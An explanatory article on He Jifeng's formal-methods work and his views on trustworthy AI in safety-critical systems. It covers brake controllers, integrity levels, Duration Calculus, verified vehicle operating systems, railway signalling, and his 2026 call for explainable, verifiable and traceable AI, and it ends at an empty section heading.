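# He Jifeng on AI in safety-critical systems such as vehicles and industrial control

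## Who is He Jifeng, and what must a safety-critical system guarantee?

He Jifeng (born in Shanghai in 1943; He is the family name) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and check that it does what its designers intended. Much of his research is on programs that run machines such as spacecraft and trains. He has also turned to artificial intelligence. In *Trustworthiness Will Be AI's Next "Deciding Point"*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Wang (2026) credits him with proposing the idea of "trustworthy AI" in 2017.

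The two interests meet in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Engineers built such systems for decades before anyone proposed putting a neural network in one. It is hard to judge what He Jifeng asks of AI without knowing what those engineers already require of ordinary software.

### Career

He Jifeng graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in 1965 and then taught at East China Normal University (ECNU), both in Shanghai. He worked in the Programming Research Group at Oxford from 1984 to 1998. Bowen and Zhu (2023), in *Jifeng He at Oxford and Beyond*, call him an important researcher on ProCoS, a set of European projects on "provably correct systems". That work led to his collaboration with Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who devised the quicksort algorithm and a logic for proving programs correct. Together they wrote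 *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998), which gives different kinds of programming language a common mathematical basis.

From Oxford he went to the United Nations University's software institute in Macau, and in 2005 he returned to ECNU. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member the same year, which is why Chinese newspapers put the title "academician" before his name. The ECNU Software Engineering Institute says it was founded in January 2002 with him as its first dean, so he apparently took the post while still working in Macau. The institute now trains students for work in aerospace, rail transit, automotive electronics and robotics, and it lists the National Engineering Research Center for Trusted Embedded Software among the national platforms that support it.

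In 2019 he became a distinguished professor at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Bowen and Zhu say his time at ECNU ended that year, but Wang still called him a tenured professor there in November 2026, so the two affiliations may well overlap. He also founded an AI research institute, which Bowen and Zhu say concentrates on AI in large industrial software systems.

His best-documented link to industrial safety is a special award that he and his team received in May 2020, at the 2019 Shanghai Science and Technology Awards, for methods of testing, analysing and assessing the safety-critical software that controls major industrial equipment. The ECNU Software Engineering Institute's *Academician He Jifeng and his team won the 2019 Shanghai Science and Technology Awards* (2020) adds that important Chinese space missions have used the methods. He Jifeng went further, telling the Shanghai magazine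 *Xinmin Weekly* (2021) that the project's results had played a part in everything from the automatic docking of the Shenzhou spacecraft with the Tiangong-1 space station to the first driverless line on the Shanghai metro. The magazine put the number of space missions at more than 50. These accounts are good evidence that engineers adopted the methods, but neither gives the number of faults the methods caught.

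On 2 July 2019, Shanghai set up an expert advisory committee on the *anquan* (a Chinese word that can mean safety or security) of the AI industry and made He Jifeng its director. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), the committee was to work on long-term planning, the evaluation of major projects, practice in key areas of application, and research on frontier topics.

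### One example: the brake controller

A computer manages the brakes of a modern car. Sensors measure how hard the driver is pressing the pedal and how fast each wheel is turning. Many times a second, the computer compares the wheels' speeds with one another and with its estimate of the car's speed. If one wheel is slowing much faster than the car, it is about to lock and skid, so the computer opens a valve to release some of the brake pressure, then reapplies it once the wheel picks up speed.

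This computer is safety-critical. It is also an embedded system, meaning it is built into a larger machine to run part of it. It exchanges messages with the engine and steering computers and acts on the wheels, so it is part of a cyber-physical system, in which networked computers sense and control physical processes.

Engineers of safety-critical systems have to guarantee the timing of each answer as well as its content. A spreadsheet that takes an extra tenth of a second to recalculate is still right, but a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels three metres in that time, so a brake command that arrives late is wrong even if its content is correct. Engineers have to meet this guarantee on cheap hardware with little power to spare, and different tasks often have to share that hardware. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, describe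 vehicle platforms on which tasks of very different importance run side by side, under tight limits on cost, space, timing and power.

The brake controller in a self-driving car depends on several earlier stages of software. Ranjbar and colleagues list the stages for a car that uses LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. The software processes the sensor data, identifies and tracks objects, works out where the car is, predicts what nearby pedestrians and vehicles will do, plans a path, and then sends commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Even a flawless brake controller doesn't help if an earlier stage fails to detect a pedestrian.

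### Safety, security and reliability

People use these three words loosely. Engineers keep them apart, because a system can have one of the properties and lack another.

Safety is freedom from harm caused by faults and mishaps, while reliability is how seldom a system fails to do its job. A brake controller that detects trouble in its own circuits every few weeks, lights a warning lamp, and hands over to plain hydraulic braking is unreliable, but the car still stops. Another controller might work perfectly for ten years and then, once, brake only the left wheels on a motorway, which makes it very reliable but unsafe. Designers regularly give up some reliability to gain safety, and this is easiest when the system can quickly reach a harmless state. A metro train can usually just stop, but stopping may be the most dangerous thing a car in the fast lane could do.

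Security is protection from people who mean harm. Ranjbar and colleagues give the example of a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which gave the attackers control of critical functions. The attack did not depend on any part of the car wearing out. Security measures can also work against safety by delaying urgent messages, such as a command to brake. Encrypting and authenticating every message takes processor time, and Ranjbar and colleagues warn that strong cryptography applied carelessly can make tasks on a small vehicle computer miss their deadlines.

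English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese mostly uses *anquan* for both, so a translator has to choose. The Shanghai government's English page uses "security" for the committee that He Jifeng directed, but the declaration the committee issued on its first day covers much more than protection against hackers. Its eight aims, as listed by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, include clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision and peaceful use. None of the eight is an engineering requirement of the kind a brake designer would recognise, and they are the committee's positions, which may not match his own in detail. In a translation of his remarks, "AI safety" or "AI security" could mean either, so it helps to check the context.

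### From hazard to integrity level

To decide how safe the brake controller has to be, engineers start with the harm it could cause. In a hazard analysis, they list the ways the function could go wrong (no braking, too little braking, unrequested braking, or braking on one side) and the situations in which each would matter. They then give each hazard an integrity level, which sets how strictly they must develop the function and how often it may fail.

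For road vehicles the governing standard is ISO 26262. Its users score every hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones);
- exposure, from E1 (the driving situation is very rare) to E4 (it is common);
- controllability, from C1 (nearly any driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (few could).

The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest grade, while 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Total loss of braking at speed scores S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, so it is graded ASIL D. If the fault only lengthened the stopping distance, and most drivers could compensate, the controllability score would drop to C2 and the grade to ASIL C.

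IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems and the basis for most industrial control standards, sets reliability targets by comparing the risk without protection to the tolerable risk. Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant would burst about once in 10 years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown system must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That puts it at Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2 of four. For functions that act often or continuously, such as brakes and speed controls, the standard sets the target in dangerous failures per hour instead.

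| Standard | Level | Target for dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A | none |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ |

Secondary sources often make the automotive figures look more regular than they are. Ranjbar and colleagues list figures that fall tenfold at each level, from 10⁻⁵ for ASIL A to 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D, but ISO 26262 gives no figure for A and the same figure for B and C. The automotive and industrial scales also do not convert neatly into each other, because a refinery explosion can kill more people than a car crash.

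A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous running. Even at that rate, a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would have three such failures every year, because together the cars run for 300 million hours.

Railways have their own standards. The current European one for software is EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. Most older papers on railway software cite EN 50128. EN 50716 keeps the four SILs and adds a "basic integrity" grade below them.

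### What the numbers leave out

The hourly targets for hardware do not apply to software. This is easy to miss, and it matters a great deal for AI.

Hardware fails at random when solder joints crack or memory cells flip. Manufacturers have enough records to estimate how often this happens, so an engineer can add up the failure rates for the parts, subtract the failures that built-in checks will catch, and compare the result with the target. The ISO 26262 figures cover only these random hardware failures.

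Software does not wear out, so a mistake in a car's brake program was there when the car left the factory, and the program will go wrong every time the triggering conditions occur. Engineers call this a systematic fault, and they can't look up a failure rate for one they haven't found. Hardware can have systematic faults too, when the circuit design is wrong.

Measuring the rate by testing is impractical at the stricter levels. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours, a team would need about 300 million hours of realistic testing without a failure. That would take a thousand test rigs 34 years of continuous running, and strictly speaking, any change to the program would mean starting again.

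So the standards prescribe a way of working. The team writes down the safety requirements, derives the design from them, and keeps a record that links each piece of code to the requirement it serves. People who did not write the code review it, and testers have to show how much of the program their tests exercised. The demands rise with the level. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests which show that every single condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, while for ASIL A it is enough, broadly, that the tests run every statement. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software that a team developed with the methods prescribed for SIL 3. It does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The link between careful process and rare failure is a well-tested engineering judgement, but there is no formula for calculating a program's failure rate from the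 process used to develop it.

The prescribed methods include mathematical proof, which is part of He Jifeng's field, formal methods. For writing software safety requirements, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 makes no recommendation on formal methods at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. The reason is that a proof covers every case the mathematical description allows, including those nobody thought to test. However, someone must first be able to write that description.

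## How did his research try to make control software reliable?

He Jifeng's research covers both writing a description of what a system must do and proving that a program satisfies it. Engineers who use the method start with a formal specification, which is a description written in mathematical language. They then replace it step by step with more detailed descriptions until they reach a program, a process computer scientists call refinement. At each step, they prove that the new description keeps every guarantee of the one before it.

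### Designs and refinement

In *Unifying Theories of Programming*, Hoare and He treat a program as a formula about what an observer could see before and after it runs. A plain letter stands for a value before the run and a dashed letter for the value afterwards, so the instruction "add one to x" becomes x′ = x + 1. A specification is also a formula, but a looser one, such as x′ > x, which requires x to increase but not by a specific amount.

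Hoare and He call their basic form of specification a design and write it P ⊢ Q. P is the precondition, which the program may take for granted when it starts, and Q is the postcondition, which it must bring about. They define it like this:

P ⊢ Q = (ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok′ ∧ Q)

Here ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", ok means that the program has started, and ok′ means that it has finished. The formula means that if the program starts when P is true, it will finish, and Q will be true when it does. If P is false at the start, the program may do anything, including run forever.

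Without the two ok variables, the theory gives wrong results for programs that loop for ever. Woodcock and Cavalcanti's *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming* gives the example of a program that loops for ever and is then supposed to set x to some constant. In the simpler theory without ok, this program is equal to one that just sets x. A brake program that hung before it reached the command to release the pressure could therefore count as correct. Adding ok and ok′ to the formula fixes this, because no later instruction can then make up for an endless loop.

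A program R refines a specification S when

[R ⇒ S]

where the square brackets mean "for all values of all the variables". Everything R can do is then something S allows. For two designs, the test has two parts. The more detailed design must accept every starting state that the original accepts, and from those states it must deliver at least what the original promised.

In the brake controller, let p be the pressure on one wheel's brake. The specification p > 0 ⊢ p′ < p means that if there is any pressure, the program must reduce it. An engineer proposes p ≥ 0 ⊢ p′ = p/2, which halves the pressure. Every p above zero is also at least zero, and half of a positive number is smaller than the number. These two facts prove that the proposal refines the specification for every possible pressure.

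Refinements also chain together, so a team can check a large system one step at a time. If the program refines the design and the design refines the requirement, then the program refines the requirement. Woodcock and Cavalcanti note that correctness has this same meaning for every kind of programming the book's unifying theory covers.

### The gas burner

A design compares the state before a run with the state after it, but a controller is meant to keep running, and many of its guarantees concern how long things last. Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn devised the Duration Calculus, a logic for such guarantees, during the first ProCoS project (1989–1991). He Jifeng worked on ProCoS but did not devise the calculus.

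Its standard example is a gas burner. Hansen and Zhou explain in *Duration Calculus* that gas has to flow for a moment before it can ignite. If the flame goes out, gas also keeps flowing until the controller detects this and shuts the valve. Some leaking is therefore unavoidable, so the designers require that gas leak for at most one twentieth of any period of 60 seconds or more. Without the 60-second minimum, any leak would break the requirement as soon as it began.

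To write this down, let Leak(t) be 1 when gas is flowing without a flame at time t, and 0 otherwise. The integral of Leak over a period is then the total leaking time in it. For every period from time b to time e, in seconds:

(e − b) ≥ 60 ⇒ 20 ∫ Leak(t) dt ≤ (e − b), with the integral running from b to e

Earlier logics could limit the time between two events. But flames fail at random, so the total accumulated time matters, and the integral expresses it directly.

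A controller can't easily check every possible period of a minute or more, so the designers choose two simpler rules:

- each leak lasts at most 1 second;
- at least 30 seconds pass between the end of one leak and the start of the next.

They then have to prove that a burner that keeps these rules also meets the requirement. Take any period of L seconds and suppose it contains n leaks. The n − 1 gaps between them last at least 30 seconds each, so 30(n − 1) ≤ L, and n is therefore at most L/30 + 1. No leak lasts more than a second, so the total leaking time is at most L/30 + 1 seconds. The requirement allows L/20 seconds, and L/30 + 1 is no greater than L/20 exactly when L is at least 60. In the university lecture *Duration Calculus III*, Westphal (2014) gets the same bound by cutting the period into 30-second pieces, each of which can contain at most one second of leaking.

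The rules meet the requirement by only a small margin. In the tightest case, a period of 63 seconds with leaks starting at 0, 31 and 62 seconds, there are 3 seconds of leaking and the requirement allows 3.15. If someone shortened the wait to 20 seconds so that the burner relit faster, four leaks could fit into 64 seconds. That would make 4 seconds of leaking when only 3.2 are allowed, and the proof would no longer work. Testers could easily miss this, because they would need to see four leaks in about a minute.

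*Hybrid Systems in TLA* calls the burner a toy example and specifies it in a rival notation at three levels of detail, each implementing the level above. Real control systems mix continuous physics, message-passing and ordinary code, and He Jifeng's own papers address this combination. In a 1994 paper, he extended CSP, Hoare's notation for programs that exchange messages, to hybrid systems, in which a digital program controls something that changes continuously, such as speed or temperature. Zhou and others later built on that paper in a language called Hybrid CSP.

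Meanwhile, other researchers had produced many variants of the Duration Calculus, each suited to one kind of program. This made it hard to chain refinements, because a requirement written in one variant and a program described in another had no common logic for comparing them. He and Xu (2003), in *Advanced features of duration calculus and their applications in sequential hybrid programs*, brought several variants into one framework for real-time languages and hybrid programs. He and Jin (2005), in *Integrating Variants of DC*, offered a method for designing systems that combine hardware and software. Both papers are theoretical, and the evidence that his group's methods work on real products comes from cars and railways.

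### An operating system for cars

*ORIENTAIS* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2012) describes a verified real-time operating system for vehicles, with about 8,000 lines of C and 60 lines of assembler. An operating system decides which of a computer's tasks runs at each moment, so a fault in it can delay a brake command even if the brake program is good. ORIENTAIS follows OSEK/VDX, a widely used standard for car operating systems.

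The team worked at three levels. They translated the standard's prose into formal specifications and proved that the functions called by application programs meet them. They modelled how the parts of the system interact in CSP and checked properties such as the absence of deadlock, in which tasks wait for one another forever. They also examined the binary code that the processor runs, to show that it uses memory safely and responds within a bounded time even when interrupted. Checking the binary matters because a compiler can introduce errors that reading the C code would not reveal.

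The work turned up several bugs. By 2012 the OSEK certification group had certified ORIENTAIS, and it was running in more than 1.38 million cars in China. That is impressive adoption for a formally verified system, but it does not show how often the system fails. The proofs cover only the operating system, so the brake and engine programs that run on it need separate proofs.

Every later proof depends on the translation from prose into mathematics. In *Formalizing Application Programming Interfaces of the OSEK/VDX Operating System Specification*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2011) had specified the standard in Hoare logic, which, like a design, pairs a precondition with a postcondition. Three of them also worked on ORIENTAIS. Other colleagues at ECNU later found the standard unclear in places.

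Zhu, Zhang and Guo (2017), in *Towards an executable semantics of automobile RTOS standard and its application*, give the example of a high-priority task that requests another run while it is still running. The standard requires the system to record the request and act on it later, but doesn't specify exactly when. If the task ends while a lower-priority task is waiting, a system can comply either by handling the request first, which runs the same task again, or by first picking the next waiting task, which runs the lower-priority one. They also found three possible readings of the command that cancels an alarm (the standard's name for a timer that triggers an action).

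To settle such questions, they studied the source code of certified systems from one Chinese supplier, iSOFT, and talked to automotive engineers. This was sensible, but it means their formal version of the standard partly reflects how one company had read it. They then compared an industrial operating system with this version and found places where the system departed from the standard. Once these were fixed, they used model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model, to confirm properties such as freedom from starvation (no task waits forever).

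Their model simplifies time by treating each operating-system service as a single uninterruptible step, although on a real processor some services can be interrupted partway through. The team also found it hard to say precisely how long a service takes. Their results are therefore stronger on the order of events than on exact timing, which is a real limitation for brakes.

He Jifeng co-authored the paper on the broader version, *Toward a Unified Executable Formal Automobile OS Kernel and Its Applications* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Engineers can run this model as well as reason about it. They can use it to verify application programs, then use the verified programs as test cases for a real operating system. These tests can reveal departures from the standard but can't prove that there are none.

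### Railway signalling

ECNU's railway work involves Casco Signal, a Shanghai company that makes train control systems. Modern metros use communication-based train control, in which trains report their positions by radio and trackside computers send each one a limit on how far it may safely go. Trains can then run closer together than under older signalling, so more depends on the software. In a 2016 Chinese presentation, *Trustworthy Construction of Communication-Based Train Control Systems*, Bao, Chen and colleagues from ECNU and Casco list accidents that motivated the work, including a rear-end collision on Shanghai's metro Line 10 in September 2011 after a signal failure. They planned to model and verify the requirements and design formally, and to test the finished implementation.

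*SMT-based Formal Verification of Synchronous Reactive Model for Zone Controller* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which He Jifeng co-authored, is a later study of the trackside computer that manages the trains in one stretch of line. It responds to a weakness in existing practice, in which engineers readily verified the part of a controller's model that switches between modes but left out the part that calculates with incoming data, so a controller could switch modes correctly and still calculate the wrong distance.

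Li and colleagues check both parts together. They model the functions, the safety requirements and the inputs from the environment in SCADE, a graphical modelling tool for safety-critical software. They then translate the model into Lustre, a language with an exact mathematical meaning. A model checker uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. If the solver finds values that violate a safety requirement, the engineers can study that specific failure. If it shows that there are none, the requirement holds for the whole model.

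The team applied this to an industrial rail system of nearly two million lines of Lustre and report that the method could handle it. This is useful evidence on scale, since critics have long doubted that formal verification could handle industrial software. It is weaker evidence on safety, because the reported success is about the size of system the method can handle, not a fall in dangerous failures. A proof about the Lustre model also doesn't cover the radio link or the trackside hardware, and it depends on whether the team described the environment's inputs correctly.

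Few signalling engineers can write such descriptions unaided. In *Formalizing Railway Interlocking Domain Specific Language*, another ECNU paper, Zhao, Chen and colleagues observe that railway experts need help from formal-methods experts throughout the modelling. To address this, they give a precise meaning to a language built for interlocking, the part of signalling that stops two trains from getting conflicting routes.

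### The model and the world

All these proofs show only that a model meets its specification, so their practical value depends on how well the model matches the physical world. In the gas-burner example, Hansen and Zhou assume that normal ventilation will clear the gas as long as the burner leaks less than one twentieth of the time. If a householder blocks the vent, the gas may still explode, even though the theorem is true. The one-second rule likewise depends on a sensor that detects when the flame has gone out and a valve that closes on command.

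Choosing what to model can hide a danger completely. In *UTP by Example*, Woodcock and Foster (2017) build a small theory of a gas from Boyle's law, with pressure, volume and temperature as the only observable quantities. They assume the container is perfectly sealed, so they leave out the amount of gas. As a result, the theory can't be used to describe a leak or prove anything about one.

Researchers in formal methods know this well, and their usual reply is to put the assumptions into the theorem. Westphal uses a level crossing. No controller can protect road users from a train that approaches arbitrarily fast, because the gates would have to close arbitrarily quickly. So the engineer writes down a maximum approach speed as an assumption, Asm, and proves

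(Ctrl ∧ Asm) ⇒ Spec

where Ctrl describes the controller and Spec the requirement. The railway now has a definite condition that it can enforce with speed limits and check with trackside sensors. An engineer who relied on testing alone would depend on the same maximum speed, possibly without ever noticing it.

I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it has a trap and a gap.

Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof that rests on them is worthless, and engineers have to check separately that their assumptions can all be true together. They also can't write down an assumption they haven't thought of. In November 2012, according to Bao and colleagues, trains on the Shenzhen metro made emergency stops because passengers' Wi-Fi devices interfered with the radio link between train and track. A flawless proof about the control logic could still have taken that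 link for granted.

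## What does he say AI needs before it controls vehicles, trains or factories?

He Jifeng wants AI to be explainable, verifiable and traceable, and he wants developers to build safety in while designing a system. He has said this about AI in general. When he listed the three properties in October 2026, he did not mention vehicles, trains or factories, and he did not specify a test, failure rate or integrity level for any of the properties. To work out what a brake controller or signalling computer would need to have these properties, we have to draw on ordinary engineering and some of his earlier thinking about how software, machinery and people fit together.

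### Cyber-physical systems, 2010

In 2010 he published a five-page article called "Cyber-Physical Systems" in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. *An Overview of CPS Research Hotspots* (Chen, Huang and Li, 2013), by three researchers at ECNU, cites it and a paper by the American computer scientist Edward Lee for the idea that engineers must understand the computing and physical worlds as one closely interacting whole. A team applying this idea to car brakes would model the brake software and a wet road together, instead of writing the software first and testing it on a wet road later. *Review on Cyber-physical Systems* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2017) also cites his 2010 article.

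A well-known Chinese definition from the same year describes a cyber-physical system as a "controllable, trustworthy and extensible" network of physical devices. The devices sense their surroundings, computing and physical processes affect each other in a feedback loop, and the system monitors or controls something physical safely and in real time. *Cyber-physical Systems: A Survey* (Wang Zhongjie and Xie Lulu, 2011) credits this definition to Ma Wenfang, who published it in a computing newspaper, though it is easy to mistake for He Jifeng's because it fits his interests so well. He Jifeng's article probably came out a few months before Ma's, so Ma may have borrowed the wording from him, but that is only a guess.

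Cyber-physical systems raised new safety problems because they opened up networks that used to be closed. Wang Zhongjie and Xie write that most industrial control networks then ran on their own internal wiring standards and could hardly exchange data with outside systems. This isolation was inconvenient, but it limited what could go wrong. Once a factory controller acts on data from elsewhere, its designers have to consider late messages, false readings and intruders. Wang Zhongjie and Xie list verification as one of six main challenges for cyber-physical systems and say it had no generally accepted standard. So verification was already a problem in 2011, before anyone seriously proposed letting large neural networks control machinery.

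### "Trustworthy AI", 2017

The newspaper reporter Wang writes that He Jifeng proposed the idea of trustworthy AI in 2017, but does not say where or quote anything he said at the time. We can therefore infer little from the date about what he meant by it then.

The Chinese word *kexin*, "trustworthy" or "trusted", was already part of the names of the national centre for embedded software where he was chief scientist and a Shanghai computing laboratory that he directed. In that field it describes software that people can rely on to do its job, ideally with evidence that it will. He probably used the word in this engineering sense for AI too, whereas many other writers use "trustworthy" AI to refer mainly to fairness and privacy.

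The Chinese government's AI development plan of July 2017 also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The European Union's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveys the ethical principles of Chinese government bodies, research institutes and companies. He Jifeng was therefore early, but these dates don't establish that he was the first to use the phrase, in China or elsewhere.

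### People as part of the system, 2021

He Jifeng was at Tongji University's transport engineering college when "Toward trustworthy human-cyber-physical systems: Theories, methods, and applications" appeared in the 1 October 2021 issue of the journal Science. Its citation has "App." where a research article would have page numbers, so it probably ran in a supplement. It should carry less weight than a research paper in Science.

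A human-cyber-physical system is a cyber-physical system whose designers include people in what they design and analyse. Other researchers had been developing the concept for several years. Liu and Wang (2020), in *Human-cyber-physical systems*, explain that the designers of early cyber-physical systems wanted more autonomy and less human involvement, and did not consider what people knew or how they behaved. This became a problem as systems grew and control had to pass back and forth between people and machines.

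Liu and Wang connect such handovers with accidents like the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. In both, software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had wrongly assumed that the crew would recognise the fault and respond correctly within seconds.

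The same mistake is possible on a road. Liu and Wang give the example of thick fog, in which a driver can't see beyond 50 metres but a computer that gathers data from the surroundings could let the driver "see" as far as 1,000 metres. A driver relying on this system might be travelling at 108 kilometres an hour when it fails. If its designers assumed that the driver would take over within four seconds, the car covers 120 metres in that time, which is 70 metres further than the driver could see when the system failed. A proof of the car's safety could be valid under the four-second assumption, but the car would still hit a lorry standing 100 metres ahead.

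A similar problem arises in factories. *Human-Cyber-Physical Systems for New-Generation Intelligent Manufacturing* describes how manufacturing moved from digital to networked production and is now moving towards heavy reliance on AI. At each stage, operators work less with the machine directly and more with the software that manages it. When something goes wrong, they may have to take over a process that nobody has run by hand for months.

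### The talk of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 He Jifeng spoke, mainly about education, at the AI session of the World Laureates Forum, a meeting of prize-winning scientists. According to *Academician He Jifeng on Three Abilities for the AI Age* (2026), a report by the Chinese news app Yangcheng Pai, he said that AI is good at carrying out tasks and producing results but poor at defining real research problems for itself and spotting hidden flaws and risks. People therefore still have to supply the body of knowledge, the standards of judgement and the goals.

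He said that students used to learn the basics to produce answers themselves, but now need them as an "inner yardstick" for checking what AI produces. Fluent but faulty output will easily mislead students who lack this knowledge. He recommended practice in debugging and in fault injection (deliberately putting a fault into a system to see what happens). He wants education to develop students' ability to define problems, verify AI output and make moral judgements.

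His claim that AI is poor at spotting hidden flaws looks too broad, since AI tools already find software bugs that human reviewers have missed. But his advice does not depend on that claim, because the safety standards' rule of independent review makes just as much sense when an AI writes the program.

Later in the talk, he said that developers should make sure systems are explainable, verifiable and traceable instead of pursuing performance alone, and that AI "should never be a black box". He also warned that as AI becomes more capable, people who misuse it can do more damage. He called for technical and governance measures to strengthen protection, identify risks and trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.

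Eleven days later, Wang also reported on the session. In Wang's paraphrase, He Jifeng thinks that trustworthiness has to be part of the whole research and development process, not just a declared principle. He Jifeng also thinks developers should use formal methods and alignment techniques (ways of making an AI's behaviour match what people intend) to put safety mechanisms in place early, at the stages of "knowledge understanding" and "risk mitigation". Wang does not explain what happens at those two stages.

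In the same article, Wang makes bolder claims, for example that AI based on statistical prediction can never be 100 per cent accurate and that AI agents may always do something unpredictable. It would be wrong to quote these as He Jifeng's view of what a train controller can achieve.

### Explainable

Engineers can trace what a conventional brake controller does. If it releases the pressure on one wheel, they can find the line of code responsible and the speed reading that triggered it. A controller might also use a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, to estimate how slippery the road is. If that component classifies a dry road as icy, engineers can still see that the brakes eased off because of the estimate, but it is much harder to explain why the estimate was wrong.

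How useful an explanation is depends on how much time there is to read it. A metro dispatcher whom an AI advises to hold a train at a platform can read the reasons before acting. Nobody can do this when a brake command has to take effect within a fraction of a second, so in that case the explanation helps the engineers who approve the design or investigate a crash. He Jifeng does not say whom the explanation is for or how detailed it has to be. An explainable controller can also be dangerous if its code clearly specifies the wrong action.

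### Verifiable

In the talk, verifying mostly meant having a knowledgeable person check what an AI has produced. This works well when AI helps to design a control system. If it drafts the shutdown sequence for a chemical plant, an engineer can check every step before the sequence controls a valve. But if the AI operates the valve itself, there is no time to check each command.

For that case, "verifiable" would have to mean that engineers can establish beforehand how the controller will behave. Given his career and Wang's mention of formal methods, he presumably means a formal specification and a proof that the system meets it. But he does not say how much of a system the proof should cover, or whether good test results would be enough where a proof is not feasible.

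His colleagues at ECNU had described how hard such systems were to verify even without learned components. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2013 that engineers mostly applied formal verification to models of cyber-physical systems because the finished systems were too complex. Many teams relied on simulation instead. Some controllers also work out their own settings while running, so nobody can check those settings in advance.

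One answer they discuss is to check the system as it runs. A runtime monitor is a simple program that watches a running system and triggers a safe fallback when the system is about to breach a limit. It only has to check what is happening, which is far easier than examining everything that could happen. Suppose a vessel is safe up to 10 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar a second, and the shutdown valve takes 5 seconds to work. The pressure could rise by 1 bar in that time, so the monitor has to act at 9 bar, whatever the AI recommends. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the valve and the maximum rate of pressure rise, which is a much smaller job than verifying the AI.

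### Traceable

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by "traceability". In safety standards, it means a record linking code to requirements. He Jifeng used it to mean the ability to find out who is responsible after something has gone wrong. A controller with a learned component needs both, but linking code to requirements is harder because no single line of a neural network corresponds to a requirement. The nearest equivalent is a record of which version of the network each vehicle uses and which data it was trained on.

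To find out who was responsible for a crash, investigators also need to know what the controller sensed, what it commanded and whether a person or the machine was in charge at each moment. Recording this for the brakes alone takes little storage. A hundred signals recorded a hundred times a second, at 8 bytes each, fill about 290 megabytes an hour. One uncompressed high-definition camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour, but without the original images it may be impossible to reproduce a mistake made by the software that interprets them. A manufacturer has to decide what to keep and for how long, and He Jifeng gives no guidance on this.

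Such records also create a privacy problem, because a log detailed enough to settle blame for a crash also shows everywhere the owner has driven. Chen and colleagues warn that cyber-physical devices easily reveal where someone is and when, and they describe protecting a car's location and its occupants' details as a serious challenge.

### Safety from the start

His demand that safety mechanisms come early is the closest to existing practice. Engineers already do a hazard analysis before they design a brake system because it saves money. Chen and colleagues observed that makers of medical systems usually left verification until the end of the design, when changes were very expensive. For a learned component, starting early would mean deciding which errors are dangerous before collecting the training data. A team that waits until the network is finished may discover that the training data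 includes hardly any pictures of pedestrians at night.

The benefit of alignment techniques is less clear for a brake controller. Developers use them mainly on AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language, where a person's request can differ from what they want. A brake controller takes no such instructions, and its purpose is already in its specification. Alignment would matter more for an AI assistant in a control room, which might raise output at an operator's request and cause a rise in pressure that the operator would not have wanted. He Jifeng does not distinguish between these cases.

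He also worries about misuse, so the early measures would have to deal with attackers as well as accidents. Chen and colleagues describe how someone can change a car's software to make the car fail, or use electromagnetic interference to disrupt its computers. A formal proof that the original software is correct doesn't protect against either attack.

### How much control should people keep?

In the talk, he left it to people to define the problem, set the standards and judge the result. For a factory or a railway, this would mean that people decide which hazards matter and how much risk is tolerable, rather than leaving an AI to infer these from data. This is a requirement for design, and he did not say that a person must supervise the machine while it runs or be able to override it.

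The amount people would have to check is a serious argument against making constant supervision a general rule. Wang Zhongjie and Xie predicted in 2011 that large cyber-physical systems would present people with more information and devices than they could handle, so the systems would have to manage much of this themselves. An operator who has to approve thousands of adjustments an hour will soon approve them without looking. But an operator who approves none may be badly prepared to step in when the automation fails, the problem researchers on human-cyber-physical systems are trying to solve. He Jifeng's three properties would help that operator only if the explanation arrived in time and the operator still knew enough about the plant to judge it.

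## Can systems that learn from data meet those requirements?

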